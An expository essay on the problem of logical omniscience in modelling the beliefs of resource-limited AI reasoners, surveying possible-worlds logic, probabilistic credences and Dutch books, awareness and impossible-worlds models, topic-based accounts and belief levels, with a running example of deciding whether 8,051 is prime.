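# Representing the beliefs of resource-limited AI reasoners

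## What goes wrong when a limited reasoner is modelled as a perfect one?

A model of belief is a mathematical description of what an agent takes to be true. An agent is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. Philosophers use these models to study knowledge, economists to predict choices, and computer scientists to specify what a program should conclude from its data. The two standard kinds are epistemic logic, which treats belief as all or nothing, and Bayesian models, which use probability theory to give each belief a strength between 0 and 1. Epistemic logic grew out of work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 and took its lasting form in the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962).

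Both kinds describe an agent that believes every logical truth and everything that follows logically from its beliefs. This assumption is called logical omniscience, and no person or machine satisfies it. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) give an example in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*. Peano's axioms, the usual foundation of arithmetic, may well entail Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Somebody can know the axioms by heart without knowing whether the conjecture is true. An AI system is in the same position with far easier questions, because it has a fixed amount of memory and usually has to answer by a deadline.

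### Belief as truth in every possible world

A statement follows logically from other statements if it cannot be false when they are all true. For example, "Zoe owns a pet" follows from "Zoe owns a dog" and "every dog is a pet". A logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", follows without any premises because it cannot be false.

Epistemic logicians treat these "ways" as objects called possible worlds. Each is one complete way things could be, as far as the question at hand is concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who wonders what is in her yard. There may be a hen and there may be a dog, which makes four worlds: both animals, only the hen, only the dog, or neither. Zoe has sharp hearing but cannot see the yard. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. In fact there is a hen and no dog, so Zoe hears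 clucking. This rules out the two worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell which of the other two is the real one. "There is a hen" is true in both, so she believes it. "There is a dog" is true in only one, so she believes neither that statement nor its denial.

Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, write W for the set of all possible worlds and W′ for the set of worlds the agent considers possible. The general rule is that the agent believes a statement φ, written Bφ, if and only if φ is true at every world in W′.

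Logical omniscience follows in three lines, much as Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, set them out:

1. The agent believes every statement in a set Γ, so every statement in Γ is true at every world in W′.
2. A statement A follows logically from Γ, so A is true at every world where all of Γ is true.
3. Therefore A is true at every world in W′, and the agent believes A.

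By the same argument, if Γ is empty, the agent believes every logical truth. Closure under a set of rules means that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by those rules. Here the rules are all those of classical logic. A familiar instance is the formula (Bφ ∧ B(φ → ψ)) → Bψ, which means that an agent who believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, also believes ψ.

In a survey of the field, Moreno (1998) calls agents logically omniscient if they believe every tautology, and perfect reasoners if their beliefs are closed under deduction. The possible-worlds model implies both properties, and "logical omniscience" commonly refers to both together.

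The derivation does not mention how the agent thinks. Jago (2007) points out in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that, on this model, the agent knows every tautology, however long it is and whatever the agent's memory, time and reasoning ability. The problem is hard to see in Zoe's case because two animals make only four worlds and the conclusions are obvious. To avoid the result, a logician has to change a line of the argument, for instance by admitting worlds where logic fails or by adding a further condition for belief.

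### The lock and the number 8,051

Suppose an agent believes the axioms of arithmetic and can add, multiply and divide. Someone it trusts tells it that a lock opens only if 8,051 is prime. The agent's beliefs now imply that the lock stays shut, because 8,051 = 83 × 97 and so is not prime. There is no possible world where the axioms hold and 8,051 is prime, so on the possible-worlds model the agent believes that the lock stays shut as soon as it is told about the lock.

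A real agent has to work this out. The schoolbook method is trial division, in which the agent divides 8,051 by each prime in turn. It can stop at the square root, just under 90, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder, so the agent finds the factorisation, 83 × 97, only after 23 divisions.

That figure depends on the method as well as the number. An agent that notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can rewrite it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) and has both factors at once. Hawke, Özgün and Berto give a milder example, in which 113 guests attend a ball. 113 is prime, but a host can know the headcount without having concluded that it is prime, even though four divisions would show it. The possible-worlds model represents the host, the agent that notices the two squares and the agent that tries each prime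 in turn as being in the same state, in which each already believes the answer.

### Credences and the Dutch book

It might seem that degrees of belief would help, since an agent halfway through its divisions could simply be unsure. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1. Standard probability theory imposes three rules on credences:

- Every credence lies between 0 and 1.
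- Every logical truth has credence 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

Credences that obey these rules are coherent. The rules leave no room for doubt about theorems, as a short argument shows. Let A be the conjunction of the axioms that a proof uses, and let T be the theorem. Since T follows from A, the statements A and not-T cannot both be true. By the addition rule, the credence in "A or not-T" is cr(A) + cr(not-T), and this sum cannot exceed 1. The same rule, applied to T and not-T, gives cr(not-T) = 1 − cr(T). Putting the two together yields

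cr(A) ≤ cr(T).

An agent that is certain of the axioms must therefore be certain of the theorem. "8,051 is not prime" is such a theorem, so a coherent agent with credence 1 in the axioms of arithmetic has credence 1 that the lock stays shut, even before it does any division.

The best-known reason for accepting the rules is about betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose an agent with credence q in a statement regards q dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and will buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. A supplement on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent with credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. The agent buys a ticket on each for a total of $1.02 and gets back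 exactly one dollar.

The lock agent can lose in the same way with a single bet. Suppose its credence that 8,051 is not prime is 0.9, and it sells for 90 cents a ticket that pays one dollar if the number is not prime. The number is not prime, so the agent pays out the dollar and loses ten cents. In general, an agent with credence q below 1 in a logical truth, or in something its certainties entail, can lose 1 − q dollars on such a ticket. The Dutch book theorem shows that whenever betting prices break any of the rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse theorem in 1955, which shows that under suitable restrictions on the bets, no set of bets at prices that obey the rules guarantees a loss.

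How much this proves about a limited agent is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several objections. An agent may decline to bet. A bookmaker may be unable to construct the winning bets without knowing some complicated logical truth; in the lock case, he needs to know how 8,051 factorises, or at least that it does. If "sure loss" means a loss that a mechanical procedure could always detect, the argument no longer covers every logical truth, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether it is logically true. And an agent with no idea whether a logical truth is true seems more reasonable if it assigns a credence of 0.5 than if it is certain without grounds.

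One reply is to weaken the rule about logical truths so that it covers only tautologies, the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"). If "cannot both be true" is read just as narrowly, the lock agent may keep its credence of 0.9 without breaking any rule. But it still loses its ten cents, so following the weaker rules no longer prevents every sure loss. These rules are also harder to follow than they seem, because long tautologies can be very hard to recognise and nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them.

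The betting argument shows that an agent with credence 0.9 has not used something that its information settles, but it gives no reason to think that 0.9 was a foolish credence after five of the 23 divisions. Calling an agent "incoherent" also doesn't distinguish credences that are slightly off from credences that are wildly off. That requires a measure of incoherence.

### What a limited agent lacks, and what it already has

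The lock agent can fail to conclude that the lock stays shut for several reasons. It may run out of time. At one division a second, an agent with ten seconds gets only as far as 29. It may also run short of memory. An agent with no room for the list of primes can divide by every whole number from 2 upwards instead, but this takes 82 divisions rather than 23, so it may run out of time as a result. An agent may also lack a rule. If it finds the factor 83 but has no rule that leads from "opens only if prime" and "not prime" to "does not open", it will never reach the conclusion, even with a faster processor. Finally, the question may never have come up. An agent that nobody has told about the lock has no reason to think about 8,051, and it may have no opinion about whether 8,052 is prime either, although the last digit shows that it is not.

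Time and memory are usually the main limits on an artificial agent's reasoning. A programmer can install a complete set of inference rules without much difficulty, but the program will still fail to derive most of what the rules allow.

In the early pages of *Knowledge and Belief*, Hintikka denied that we can infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" merely because q follows from p, since the person "may fail to see that p entails q". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it wrong to call a person inconsistent for knowing the axioms of a theory but missing a distant consequence, because in ordinary life the word suggests that someone is irrational or dishonest. He proposed new terms instead, calling q "defensible" given what the person knows and the denial of q "indefensible". Critics replied that "indefensible" faults a statement when the shortcoming is in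 the agent's ability to reason.

In the same book, Hintikka mentioned but did not favour another reading, in which the operator stands for what follows from the agent's knowledge rather than for the knowledge itself. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, adopted this reading for belief and named the two notions separately. An explicit belief is one the agent holds or can use without further reasoning. An implicit belief is whatever follows logically from the explicit beliefs, whether or not the agent has worked it out. When the agent first hears about the lock, it explicitly believes the axioms and the conditional about the lock. Its belief that the lock stays shut is implicit, and becomes explicit only when the agent derives it. As an account of implicit belief, the possible-worlds model is no longer false, but it does not show which conclusions the agent can act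 on.

A defender of the perfect model can try to do without the distinction. In *Logical omniscience*, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that "credence" is a theoretical term, so nobody directly observes a credence below 1 in a necessary truth. The evidence for such credences consists of remarks ("I don't know the 12th digit of pi"), miscounted change and bad chess moves, and some of it reflects uncertainty about words. A man in a T-shirt may be quite sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but say he does not know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature, because he lacks a fact about the Fahrenheit scale.

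Schwarz thinks this explanation fails in the hard cases. For example, a weak chess player might make a move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two. Somebody could explain the mate to him step by step (the bishop goes here, then you must do one of two things, then comes mate), and none of the steps would be new to him. He had all the information but had not put it into a form he could act on. The lock agent is in the same position. It knows what "prime" means and how to divide by 83, so it isn't missing any fact about words.

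### Is the idealisation harmless?

A physicist who leaves out friction can still predict where a ball will land, and epistemic logicians could defend their own simplifications in the same way. Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, treats epistemic logic as descriptive, like the idealised models of the sciences. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, instead defends logical omniscience as a requirement of rationality. He holds that our everyday judgements about who is being reasonable support this requirement, even though they seem to count against it.

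Robert Stalnaker objected in 1991 that this simplification removes what needs to be studied. He wrote that any kind of information processing is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". An agent that already believes every consequence of its data has no reason to calculate, consult a proof or stop and think. Stalnaker found it hard to see what use a logic of knowledge could have if it could harmlessly leave out calculation and thought, which are central to rationality.

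The objection is a practical one for anyone building an agent. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque describe actual knowledge as the conclusions available for informing action, and argue that nobody can tell what knowledge a set of formulas gives a machine without specifying what reasoning the machine will do. A robot might have ten seconds to decide whether to try a lock or look for another way out, and its designer wants to know what it will believe when the time is up. The possible-worlds model gives the same answer whether the robot has a millisecond, ten seconds or a week, so it doesn't help the designer choose a processor, a deadline or a search method. One design they cite, from Robert Kowalski, has the agent take in data, reason for a bounded time, act, and begin again, so its actions depend on how far its reasoning gets in that time.

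Halpern and Pucella grant that omniscience is not always a problem, but they list fields where it is. In distributed computing, the knowledge needed to perform optimally may require calculations that no efficient algorithm can carry out if a famous open conjecture of computer science is true. Game theorists may want to predict what players will do when the equilibrium of their game is hard to compute. In computer security, analysts reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large composite number. This last case is the lock problem on a larger scale. Trial division would have to test roughly 10^297 primes to factor the product of two 300-digit primes. An omniscient adversary would already know the factors, so a model with such adversaries would classify as insecure every system whose safety depends on their not knowing them.

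The comparison with friction therefore holds only in some cases. The model describes Zoe well because her conclusions take almost no effort. The error grows as the effort a conclusion requires exceeds what the agent has available, and the model includes no measure of that gap. Smithies's defence does not solve this problem. Even if perfect rationality does require certainty about 8,051, that standard offers no guidance to an agent with time for only ten divisions.

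### Three tests for a model of belief

Any proposed replacement has to answer three questions, and the perfect model's own answers are a useful baseline.

Models of a perfect reasoner count too much as belief when applied to a limited one. The possible-worlds model counts everything that follows from the reasoner's beliefs, and coherent credences make every consequence of a certainty certain too. But a bare list of sentences, with no closure under consequence, would count too little. Hawke, Özgün and Berto point out that nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late, yet such a list could include the first without the second.

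*What can the agent infer, and how much computation does it take?* The perfect model assumes the agent can infer everything with no computation. A usable answer for the lock agent would separate what it can infer in ten divisions from what it can infer in 23, and would state which rules it can use.

Models of perfect reasoners cannot represent an agent that holds contradictory beliefs without noticing. Suppose that a locksmith, whom the agent also trusts, says that the lock does open. This contradicts the axioms and the conditional about 8,051 taken together, but nobody will notice before the 23rd division. No possible world makes all these beliefs true, so W′ is empty. Every statement is then trivially true "at every world in W′", and the agent believes everything, including that 2 + 2 = 5. Most epistemic logics avoid this by requiring W′ to contain at least one world, which makes contradictory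 beliefs impossible by definition. Probability theory cannot represent the agent either, since no coherent set of credences gives 1 to each of these statements. A real agent would keep all of these beliefs and go on dividing, without believing that 2 + 2 = 5.

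## Can logic describe an agent that misses consequences of its own beliefs?

The proof of logical omniscience assumes that an agent believes whatever is true at every world in W′ and that logic holds at all of those worlds. To model an agent that misses some consequences of its beliefs, logicians can represent its beliefs with a set of sentences instead of worlds, include worlds where logic fails, or require something for belief beyond truth at every world in W′.

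### Stored sentences and incomplete rules

The simplest repair is a list. Halpern and Pucella write C(w) for the set of sentences on the agent's list at world w, and the rule for belief becomes:

Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is in C(w).

If an agent's beliefs are represented as a list of sentences, any list is allowed, even one that omits obvious consequences of its own sentences, and nothing in the list explains why it includes one sentence and not another.

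Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, supplied a reason by adding a reasoner. His agent has a set of initial beliefs, here written Δ, and a set of inference rules, ρ, which may be incomplete. This resembles a knowledge-based program, which has a database of statements and a mechanism for drawing conclusions from them. The clause is:

Bφ is true if and only if the rules in ρ lead from Δ to φ.

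In this model, a lock agent that can divide but lacks the rule for the last step believes that 8,051 is not prime but never believes that the lock stays shut. If the programmer adds the missing rule, the agent believes the conclusion immediately. The clause requires only that a derivation exist, so a derivation with 23 divisions counts the same as a derivation with one.

For some purposes, it is acceptable to ignore how long an agent's reasoning takes. Security analysts often assume a Dolev-Yao adversary, who can split a joined message into its parts and decrypt a message if he has the key, but cannot break the encryption any other way. Halpern and Pucella describe his knowledge with an algorithm that searches for a derivation by these rules. The length of the search doesn't matter to an analyst who wants to know what such an adversary could ever extract.

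Kaplan and Schubert (2000) also leave the choice of reasoning mechanism to the modeller, but they require an agent's beliefs to grow through a finite computation. If the mechanism meets certain conditions, one agent can reason soundly about another's beliefs by simulating the other's mechanism with its own.

### Situations that leave a question open

Levesque kept the idea that a belief holds across a range of scenarios, but replaced possible worlds with situations. A situation can support the truth of a statement, its falsity, both or neither. It supports the truth of "not φ" if it supports the falsity of φ, and the truth of "φ or ψ" if it supports the truth of at least one of them. The agent explicitly believes φ if and only if every situation it considers supports the truth of φ. Implicit belief still uses ordinary possible worlds. The agent implicitly believes φ if and only if φ is true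 in every possible world compatible with the situations it considers.

A situation that supports neither p nor "not p" also fails to support "p or not p", so an agent that considers such a situation does not believe this logical truth. A situation that supports both p and "not p" also supports "if p then q", because "if p then q" amounts to "not p or q". But it need not support q, so an agent that considers this situation can believe p and "if p then q" without believing q.

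Fagin and Halpern (1988), in *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, examined the limits of this approach. They called an agent aware of a basic statement p if it believes "p or not p". An agent that is aware of every basic statement in a tautology believes the tautology, however long it is. This is because each situation the agent considers supports at least one truth value for each of those statements. Choosing one supported value for each gives an ordinary possible world, in which the tautology is true. The situation supports every combination of those statements that is true in that world, including the tautology.

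Levesque's logic is therefore a better model of an agent that has never considered a question than of one that has run out of time. It also gives an odd account of an agent that believes both premises but hasn't combined them, because such an agent must treat as possible a situation where p is both true and false.

### Awareness as a filter

Fagin and Halpern's own proposal, first set out in a preliminary report of the same title (1985), keeps ordinary possible worlds and adds a filter. At each world w the agent has a set A(w) of statements of which it is aware, and:

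The agent explicitly believes φ at w if and only if φ is true at every world in W′ and φ is in A(w).

Explicit belief is thus implicit belief plus awareness. The model's predictions depend on what "aware" means. *Awareness*, a handbook chapter by Schipper (2014), describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. On this reading, an agent is aware of a statement if it has all the concepts the statement uses. The lock agent knows what locks and prime numbers are, so it is aware of "the lock stays shut". That statement is also true at every world in W′, so the agent explicitly believes it before doing any division.

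Fagin and Halpern recognised that a model of limited reasoning needs more freedom, so they let A(w) be any set of statements. An agent can then believe "p and q" but not "q and p". For the lock agent, the modeller puts the axioms and the statement about the lock into A(w), leaves out "8,051 is not prime" and "the lock stays shut", and adds these two after the 23rd division. The model is then correct at every stage. But "aware of" now means "has worked out", and the modeller has to know from another source what the agent has worked out.

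Halpern and Pucella find a further problem when they apply awareness to primality. The model can describe the lock agent with a single world, where 8,051 is composite and the lock stays shut. This leaves out the agent's thought that the lock might open. A robot deciding whether to try the lock needs that possibility in its model.

Two recent papers change the filter. Song (2022) presents a logic that computes awareness from the agent's belief base, its stock of explicit beliefs, so the modeller no longer has to specify A(w) separately. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, argue that the filter counts too much as explicit knowledge. In their example, two students answer the exam question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" Both implicitly know all the geometry they need, but one is not aware of the theorem about exterior angles, or of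 an intermediate result that depends on it. The question makes her aware of the statement that x is 30 degrees, which follows from her implicit knowledge. By Fagin and Halpern's definition she therefore explicitly knows the answer, although she has no way to derive it.

Kubono and Tojo address this by linking two worlds as indistinguishable to an agent when they differ only in statements she is unaware of. To know something explicitly, she must be aware of it, and it must be true at every world she can reach through any chain of these new links and the ordinary ones. The weaker student cannot tell the actual world from one where the intermediate result is false. An ordinary link leads from that second world to one where x is not 30 degrees, so she does not know the answer.

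The remedy deals with missing concepts and forgotten theorems. Kubono and Tojo explicitly exclude the case of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate because the search is too large. In their logic, an agent still knows every logical truth built from basic statements it is aware of.

### Worlds where logic fails

Jaakko Hintikka in 1975 and Veikko Rantala in a series of papers took the other route and admitted impossible worlds, scenarios where the laws of logic may fail. In Halpern and Pucella's version, W′ can contain worlds from outside W, the set of possible worlds. Each impossible world comes with a list of sentences, and a sentence is true there if and only if it is on the list. The clause for belief looks the same as before:

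Bφ is true if and only if φ is true at every world in W′, possible or impossible.

The lock agent now considers two worlds. At the possible one, 8,051 is composite and the lock stays shut. At the impossible one, the list contains the axioms of arithmetic, the statement about the lock, "8,051 is prime" and "the lock opens". The agent believes the axioms and the statement about the lock, because they are true at both worlds, and has no belief about whether the lock will open. After the 23rd division it discards the impossible world and believes that the lock stays shut. Unlike the awareness model, this one represents the agent's uncertainty as two possibilities it has not ruled out.

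It is difficult to decide which impossible worlds to include. Hintikka favoured Rantala's urn models, where the stock of objects can change between draws, so an inconsistency shows up only after enough draws. Halpern and Pucella say that neither this proposal nor others explain how to generate the worlds, even for a simple primality problem. They suggest starting from a rough description of the situation and removing worlds that fail a test that takes little computation. If the agent cares whether each of k numbers is prime, the description gives 2^k worlds, one for each combination of prime and composite.

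With 8,051 and 8,052 there are four worlds. Testing for division by 2 removes the two where 8,052 is prime. Dividing by the next nine primes removes none, and the 23rd division leaves one world. Here the model does follow the agent's progress, but the modeller has to supply the test that removes worlds. The clause for belief applies only to the worlds that remain.

The same method shows how contradictions can enter a model unnoticed. Halpern and Pucella imagine rules under which female students may play sports and female faculty members may not. Somebody who builds worlds directly from these rules will include one where a woman is both a student and a faculty member, so she both may and may not play.

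### When the approaches are equivalent

Earlier logicians had proved that stored sentences, awareness, knowledge algorithms and impossible worlds are equally expressive in one sense, though they look very different. For any finite set F of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model where those facts hold and the agent believes exactly the sentences in F.

The proof shows how each approach can represent F. In the first approach, F is the list. In the algorithmic approach, the algorithm answers "Yes" to exactly the sentences in F. With impossible worlds, the agent considers a single world whose list is F. With awareness, the agent considers no worlds, so every sentence is trivially true throughout W′, and setting its awareness set to F limits its beliefs to those sentences.

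These models are so general that no principle about belief holds in all of them, because F can be empty, or contain "p and q" without p. A modeller who wants the agent to make even the most obvious inferences has to add them as further conditions.

Halpern and Pucella show that the equivalence fails if the agent must consider at least one possible world. All its beliefs must then be true at that world, so neither an awareness model nor an impossible-worlds model can represent an agent that believes both p and "not p". Stored sentences and algorithms still can, because their clauses do not contain W′. Without the requirement of a possible world, an impossible-worlds model can too, if all the worlds the agent considers are impossible.

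Probability makes a larger difference. To give an agent credences, the modeller distributes a total weight of 1 over the worlds in W′. The agent's credence in a statement is the total weight of the worlds where the statement is true. In an awareness model these are ordinary possible worlds, so the credences are coherent. The lock agent therefore has credence 1 that 8,051 is composite, whatever its awareness set contains, because the filter limits the agent's beliefs about its credences without changing the credences.

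With impossible worlds, the modeller can give the agent a credence of 0.9 that 8,051 is composite, as in the betting example, by putting a weight of 0.9 on the world where it is composite and 0.1 on the world where it is prime. The agent's credences in a statement and its negation may add up to more than 1 if some world with positive weight has both on its list, or to less than 1 if some such world has neither. Halpern and Pucella prove that, if W′ need not contain any possible world, the rules of probability require only that each credence lie between 0 and 1, so the model would also permit a credence of 0.001 that 8,051 is composite.

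Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing between the approaches based on why the agent is ignorant, even where they can represent the same beliefs. They recommend awareness for somebody who cannot conceive of one of the outcomes of a military attack, and an algorithm for the Dolev–Yao adversary, whose methods the analyst knows. Awareness is also more convenient if Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper has decrypted her message but doesn't know the eavesdropper's method. She can assign probabilities to worlds where the eavesdropper is aware of the contents and worlds where the eavesdropper is not. Halpern and Pucella prefer impossible worlds for somebody who doesn't know whether a number is prime.

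### Easy steps add up

A model of a limited agent should not make it look foolish. An agent that believes p and "if p then q", and is thinking about q, will normally believe q. It is tempting to require belief to be closed under steps as easy as this one, while leaving hard theorems out of reach. This cannot work, as the following argument shows:

1. Suppose that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by one easy step.
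2. Let A be any logical consequence of its beliefs. Standard proof systems contain a proof of A where each line is either one of those beliefs or follows from earlier lines by one easy step.
3. The agent believes the first line that it has to derive. It then believes the next, which is one easy step from things it already believes, and so on down to A.

The agent is therefore logically omniscient. To avoid this, the modeller has to let at least one easy step fail. In an impossible-worlds model, the agent might then consider a world where p and "if p then q" are true but q is not, which seems an elementary mistake. The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper use this dilemma to argue that existing impossible-worlds models fail to describe an agent that is competent at logic without being omniscient.

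In the lock example, each of the 23 divisions is easy. If the agent's beliefs are closed under single divisions, it has the factors from the start. If they are not, the model must include a division that the agent fails to make, and it is hard to see why the agent could divide by 37 but not by 41.

Hawke and colleagues describe a middle way proposed by Mark Jago. He ranks impossible worlds by how logically plausible they are, so that an agent can rule out blatant impossibilities, such as 2 + 2 = 5, but not subtle ones, such as Fermat's last theorem being false. This captures a real difference between mistakes, but it does not escape the argument, which applies to any fixed set of beliefs. If the set leaves out some consequence, then at some easy step in the derivation of that consequence, the agent believes the premises but not the conclusion.

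The better reply is that an agent can miss a step and still be competent. An agent that has just divided by 37 has not yet divided by 41, but it will if it has another second. Its competence is in what it can do next, which a description of its present beliefs leaves out. Bjerring and Skipper therefore want a model that represents what agents can infer as well as what they believe. In *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, Solaki (2017) likewise builds models where an agent has to take reasoning steps to gain a belief, and other logicians index belief directly by effort.

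### Belief and subject matter

Hawke and colleagues reject an assumption behind the dilemma, that every obvious consequence is the result of a step. Nobody infers that Jones is late from the fact that he is horrendously late, because the first is already part of the content of the second. In their logic, which concerns knowledge, the content of a statement consists of the worlds where it is true and its topic, meaning what it is about. They also divide an agent's knowledge into frames of mind. The clause is:

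The agent knows φ in frame of mind i if and only if the topic of φ is part of the topic of i, and φ is true at every world compatible with i.

In an example from Robert Stalnaker, William III of England could know that England would avoid war with France without knowing that it would avoid nuclear war with France. The second statement follows from the first, but it introduces a topic he had no grasp of, nuclear weapons. Similarly, somebody who knows p need not know "p or q", because q may introduce a new topic. But anybody who knows "p and q" also knows p, because p is true wherever "p and q" is true and introduces no new topic.

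Frames of mind explain why an agent can miss a conclusion even when it understands all the topics involved. In another of their examples, Jones knows that Mary lives in New York, that Fred lives in Boston, and which city is further north. He has not realised that Mary must travel north to visit Fred, because he holds these facts in different frames and has not put them together.

An agent can lose knowledge by combining what it knows in different frames of mind. Suppose Mary has checked her tax return carefully and knows that it contains no mistakes. In another frame of mind, she knows that her reliable accountant has reported one, although he is wrong. When she combines the two, she reasonably begins to doubt her own checking and no longer knows that the return is correct. Hawke and colleagues conclude that even "what the agent could infer" is not the same as everything that follows from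 its knowledge.

This account gives a principled reason for treating some obvious consequences differently from others. It is less useful for describing the lock agent, because within a single frame of mind, knowledge is closed under every consequence that stays on topic. If the agent holds the axioms and the statement about the lock in one frame, and that frame also covers whether the lock opens, the agent knows, without dividing anything, that the lock stays shut.

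Hawke and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture follows from Peano's axioms, their logic implies that anyone who knows the axioms, together with the fact that the conjecture is either true or not true, also knows the conjecture. They suggest that when we say somebody knows two things, we may mean that she knows each in a different frame, and they sketch a revised definition to match. The revised logic can describe an agent that misses a consequence because it has not combined its frames, but not one that has all the premises in the same frame and needs time to calculate.

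Hawke and colleagues give a separate explanation for long sentences. Their logic implies that anybody who knows that roses are red also knows the same statement with a thousand negations in front of it. They say that somebody who hesitates over the longer sentence lacks knowledge about the sentence, not about roses. But an artificial agent needs time and memory to parse a sentence, so its designer still has to account for them. Hawke and colleagues do not claim to cover this, since they set aside what a computationally bounded agent knows.

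Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) use topics to define ignorance in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*. They say an agent is ignorant whether φ if it does not grasp the topic of φ, or if it considers some worlds where φ is true and others where φ is false. They restate omniscience as the principle that if an agent is not ignorant of a statement, it is not ignorant of any of that statement's consequences.

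This principle already fails in ordinary possible-worlds models of ignorance, for a slightly artificial reason. An agent is never ignorant whether "p and not p" is true, since it is false in every possible world, yet this contradiction implies every q, including those the agent has no idea about. Topics also block the principles that an agent is never ignorant of a logical truth and that it is equally ignorant of equivalent statements. But both principles hold again once the agent grasps the topics involved, as the lock agent does.

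If the lock depended on the product of two 300-digit primes instead of 8,051, these models would hardly change. The agent would still have one world with a statement missing from its awareness set, or two worlds of which one is impossible, or the same frames of mind. Konolige's rules would still lead to the answer. Yet trial division by primes takes 23 divisions to factor 8,051 and about 10^297 to factor the larger number. The models can represent that an agent has missed the conclusion in either case, but they contain no measure of how much work it would need to reach it.

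## How much can an agent infer with a fixed amount of effort?

To measure how much work a conclusion takes, we need a unit of work. Logicians have tried several, including the number of assumptions an agent makes for the sake of argument, the number of times it applies a rule, and the running time of its program. Whether the lock agent counts as able to reach its conclusion depends on the unit chosen.

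### Belief levels

Yongmei Liu, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Hector Levesque proposed in 2004 to count the assumptions an agent makes. They gave the agent a series of belief levels instead of a single set of explicit beliefs. Level 0 contains what the agent has stored and some immediate consequences, and each further level allows one more split into cases. Klassen and colleagues, who built a later version, interpreted "φ is in level k" to mean that the agent needs at most k units of effort to confirm φ when asked about it.

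Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, analyse a version where the agent stores its beliefs as clauses. A clause is a series of basic statements, or negations of basic statements, joined by "or". Without any splits, the agent can use only unit propagation, which means that once it has a basic statement or its negation on its own, it deletes whatever this rules out from its other clauses. From "p or q" and "not p", for instance, it gets q. It may also weaken what it has, for example from q to "q or r". For statements that are either true or false, the rules for belief are:

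- The agent believes a clause φ at level 0 if and only if unit propagation and weakening lead from its stored clauses to φ.
- The agent believes φ at level k + 1 if and only if there is some basic statement q such that it would believe φ at level k after adding q to its clauses, and also after adding "not q" instead.

Suppose the agent has stored "p or q" and "p or not q". These clauses entail p, but neither is a basic statement, so unit propagation has nothing to start from and p is not in level 0. At level 1 the agent may split on q. If q is true, it deletes "not q" from the second clause, which leaves p. If q is false, it deletes q from the first clause, which also leaves p. It gets p in both cases, so p is in level 1.

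A split can also have more than two cases. *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (Schwering, 2017) gives an example in which an agent believes that Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and that her father is rich, whoever he is. At level 0 the agent does not believe "Frank is rich or Fred is rich." At level 1 it does, because it can split on who the father is. If he is Frank, then Frank is rich, and if he is Fred, then Fred is rich. The agent can dismiss every other case because it contradicts the first belief.

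Each level includes all the beliefs from the levels below it, and every belief at any level follows from the stored clauses. If the agent may make as many splits as there are basic statements in its clauses and the question, it reaches every logical consequence. The levels therefore start near explicit belief and end at implicit belief. An agent with contradictory clauses may not detect the contradiction at a low level, but at a high enough level it believes every statement.

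### What a level costs

Chen and colleagues give a procedure for deciding whether a statement is in level k. If m is the combined length of the stored clauses and the question, the time it takes grows no faster than

2^k × m^(k+3).

For any fixed k this is a polynomial in m, which is the usual standard for a feasible computation. But the exponent of m grows with k. When m is 100, each additional level multiplies the bound by 200, so level 2 may take 40,000 times as long as level 0. Chen and colleagues also give strong evidence that no procedure can keep the exponent from growing with k.

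Levels are useful in practice only if low ones are usually enough. Schwering hypothesizes that one or two splits suffice for many practical tasks. He tested a program based on belief levels on Sudoku and Minesweeper, and low levels often gave good results. Both puzzles have a few exact rules, so the result is weaker evidence about a household robot, whose stored beliefs are more varied.

The computational complexity changes if the level is part of the question, as in "Can the agent reach φ with k splits?", instead of being fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Deciding whether φ follows from the clauses at all is in co-NP, a class that most complexity theorists believe to be easier. So it can be harder to determine whether a limited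 agent could reach a conclusion than whether the conclusion follows from its beliefs.

The reason is that a limited agent has to use its splits well. An unlimited reasoner can split on every basic statement in any order. Suppose instead that an agent has two splits and these four clauses, adapted from an example in the same paper:

- p or q or t
- p or not q or t
- not p or r or t
- not p or not r or t

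The clauses entail t. If the agent splits on p first, it can derive t in both cases. When p is false, the first two clauses shrink to "q or t" and "not q or t", and a split on q gives t. When p is true, the last two shrink in the same way, and a split on r gives t. But if the agent splits on q first and then on p, it can't derive t when p is true, because it has no split left for r. A decision procedure may have to check many sequences of splits before it can conclude that none of them works.

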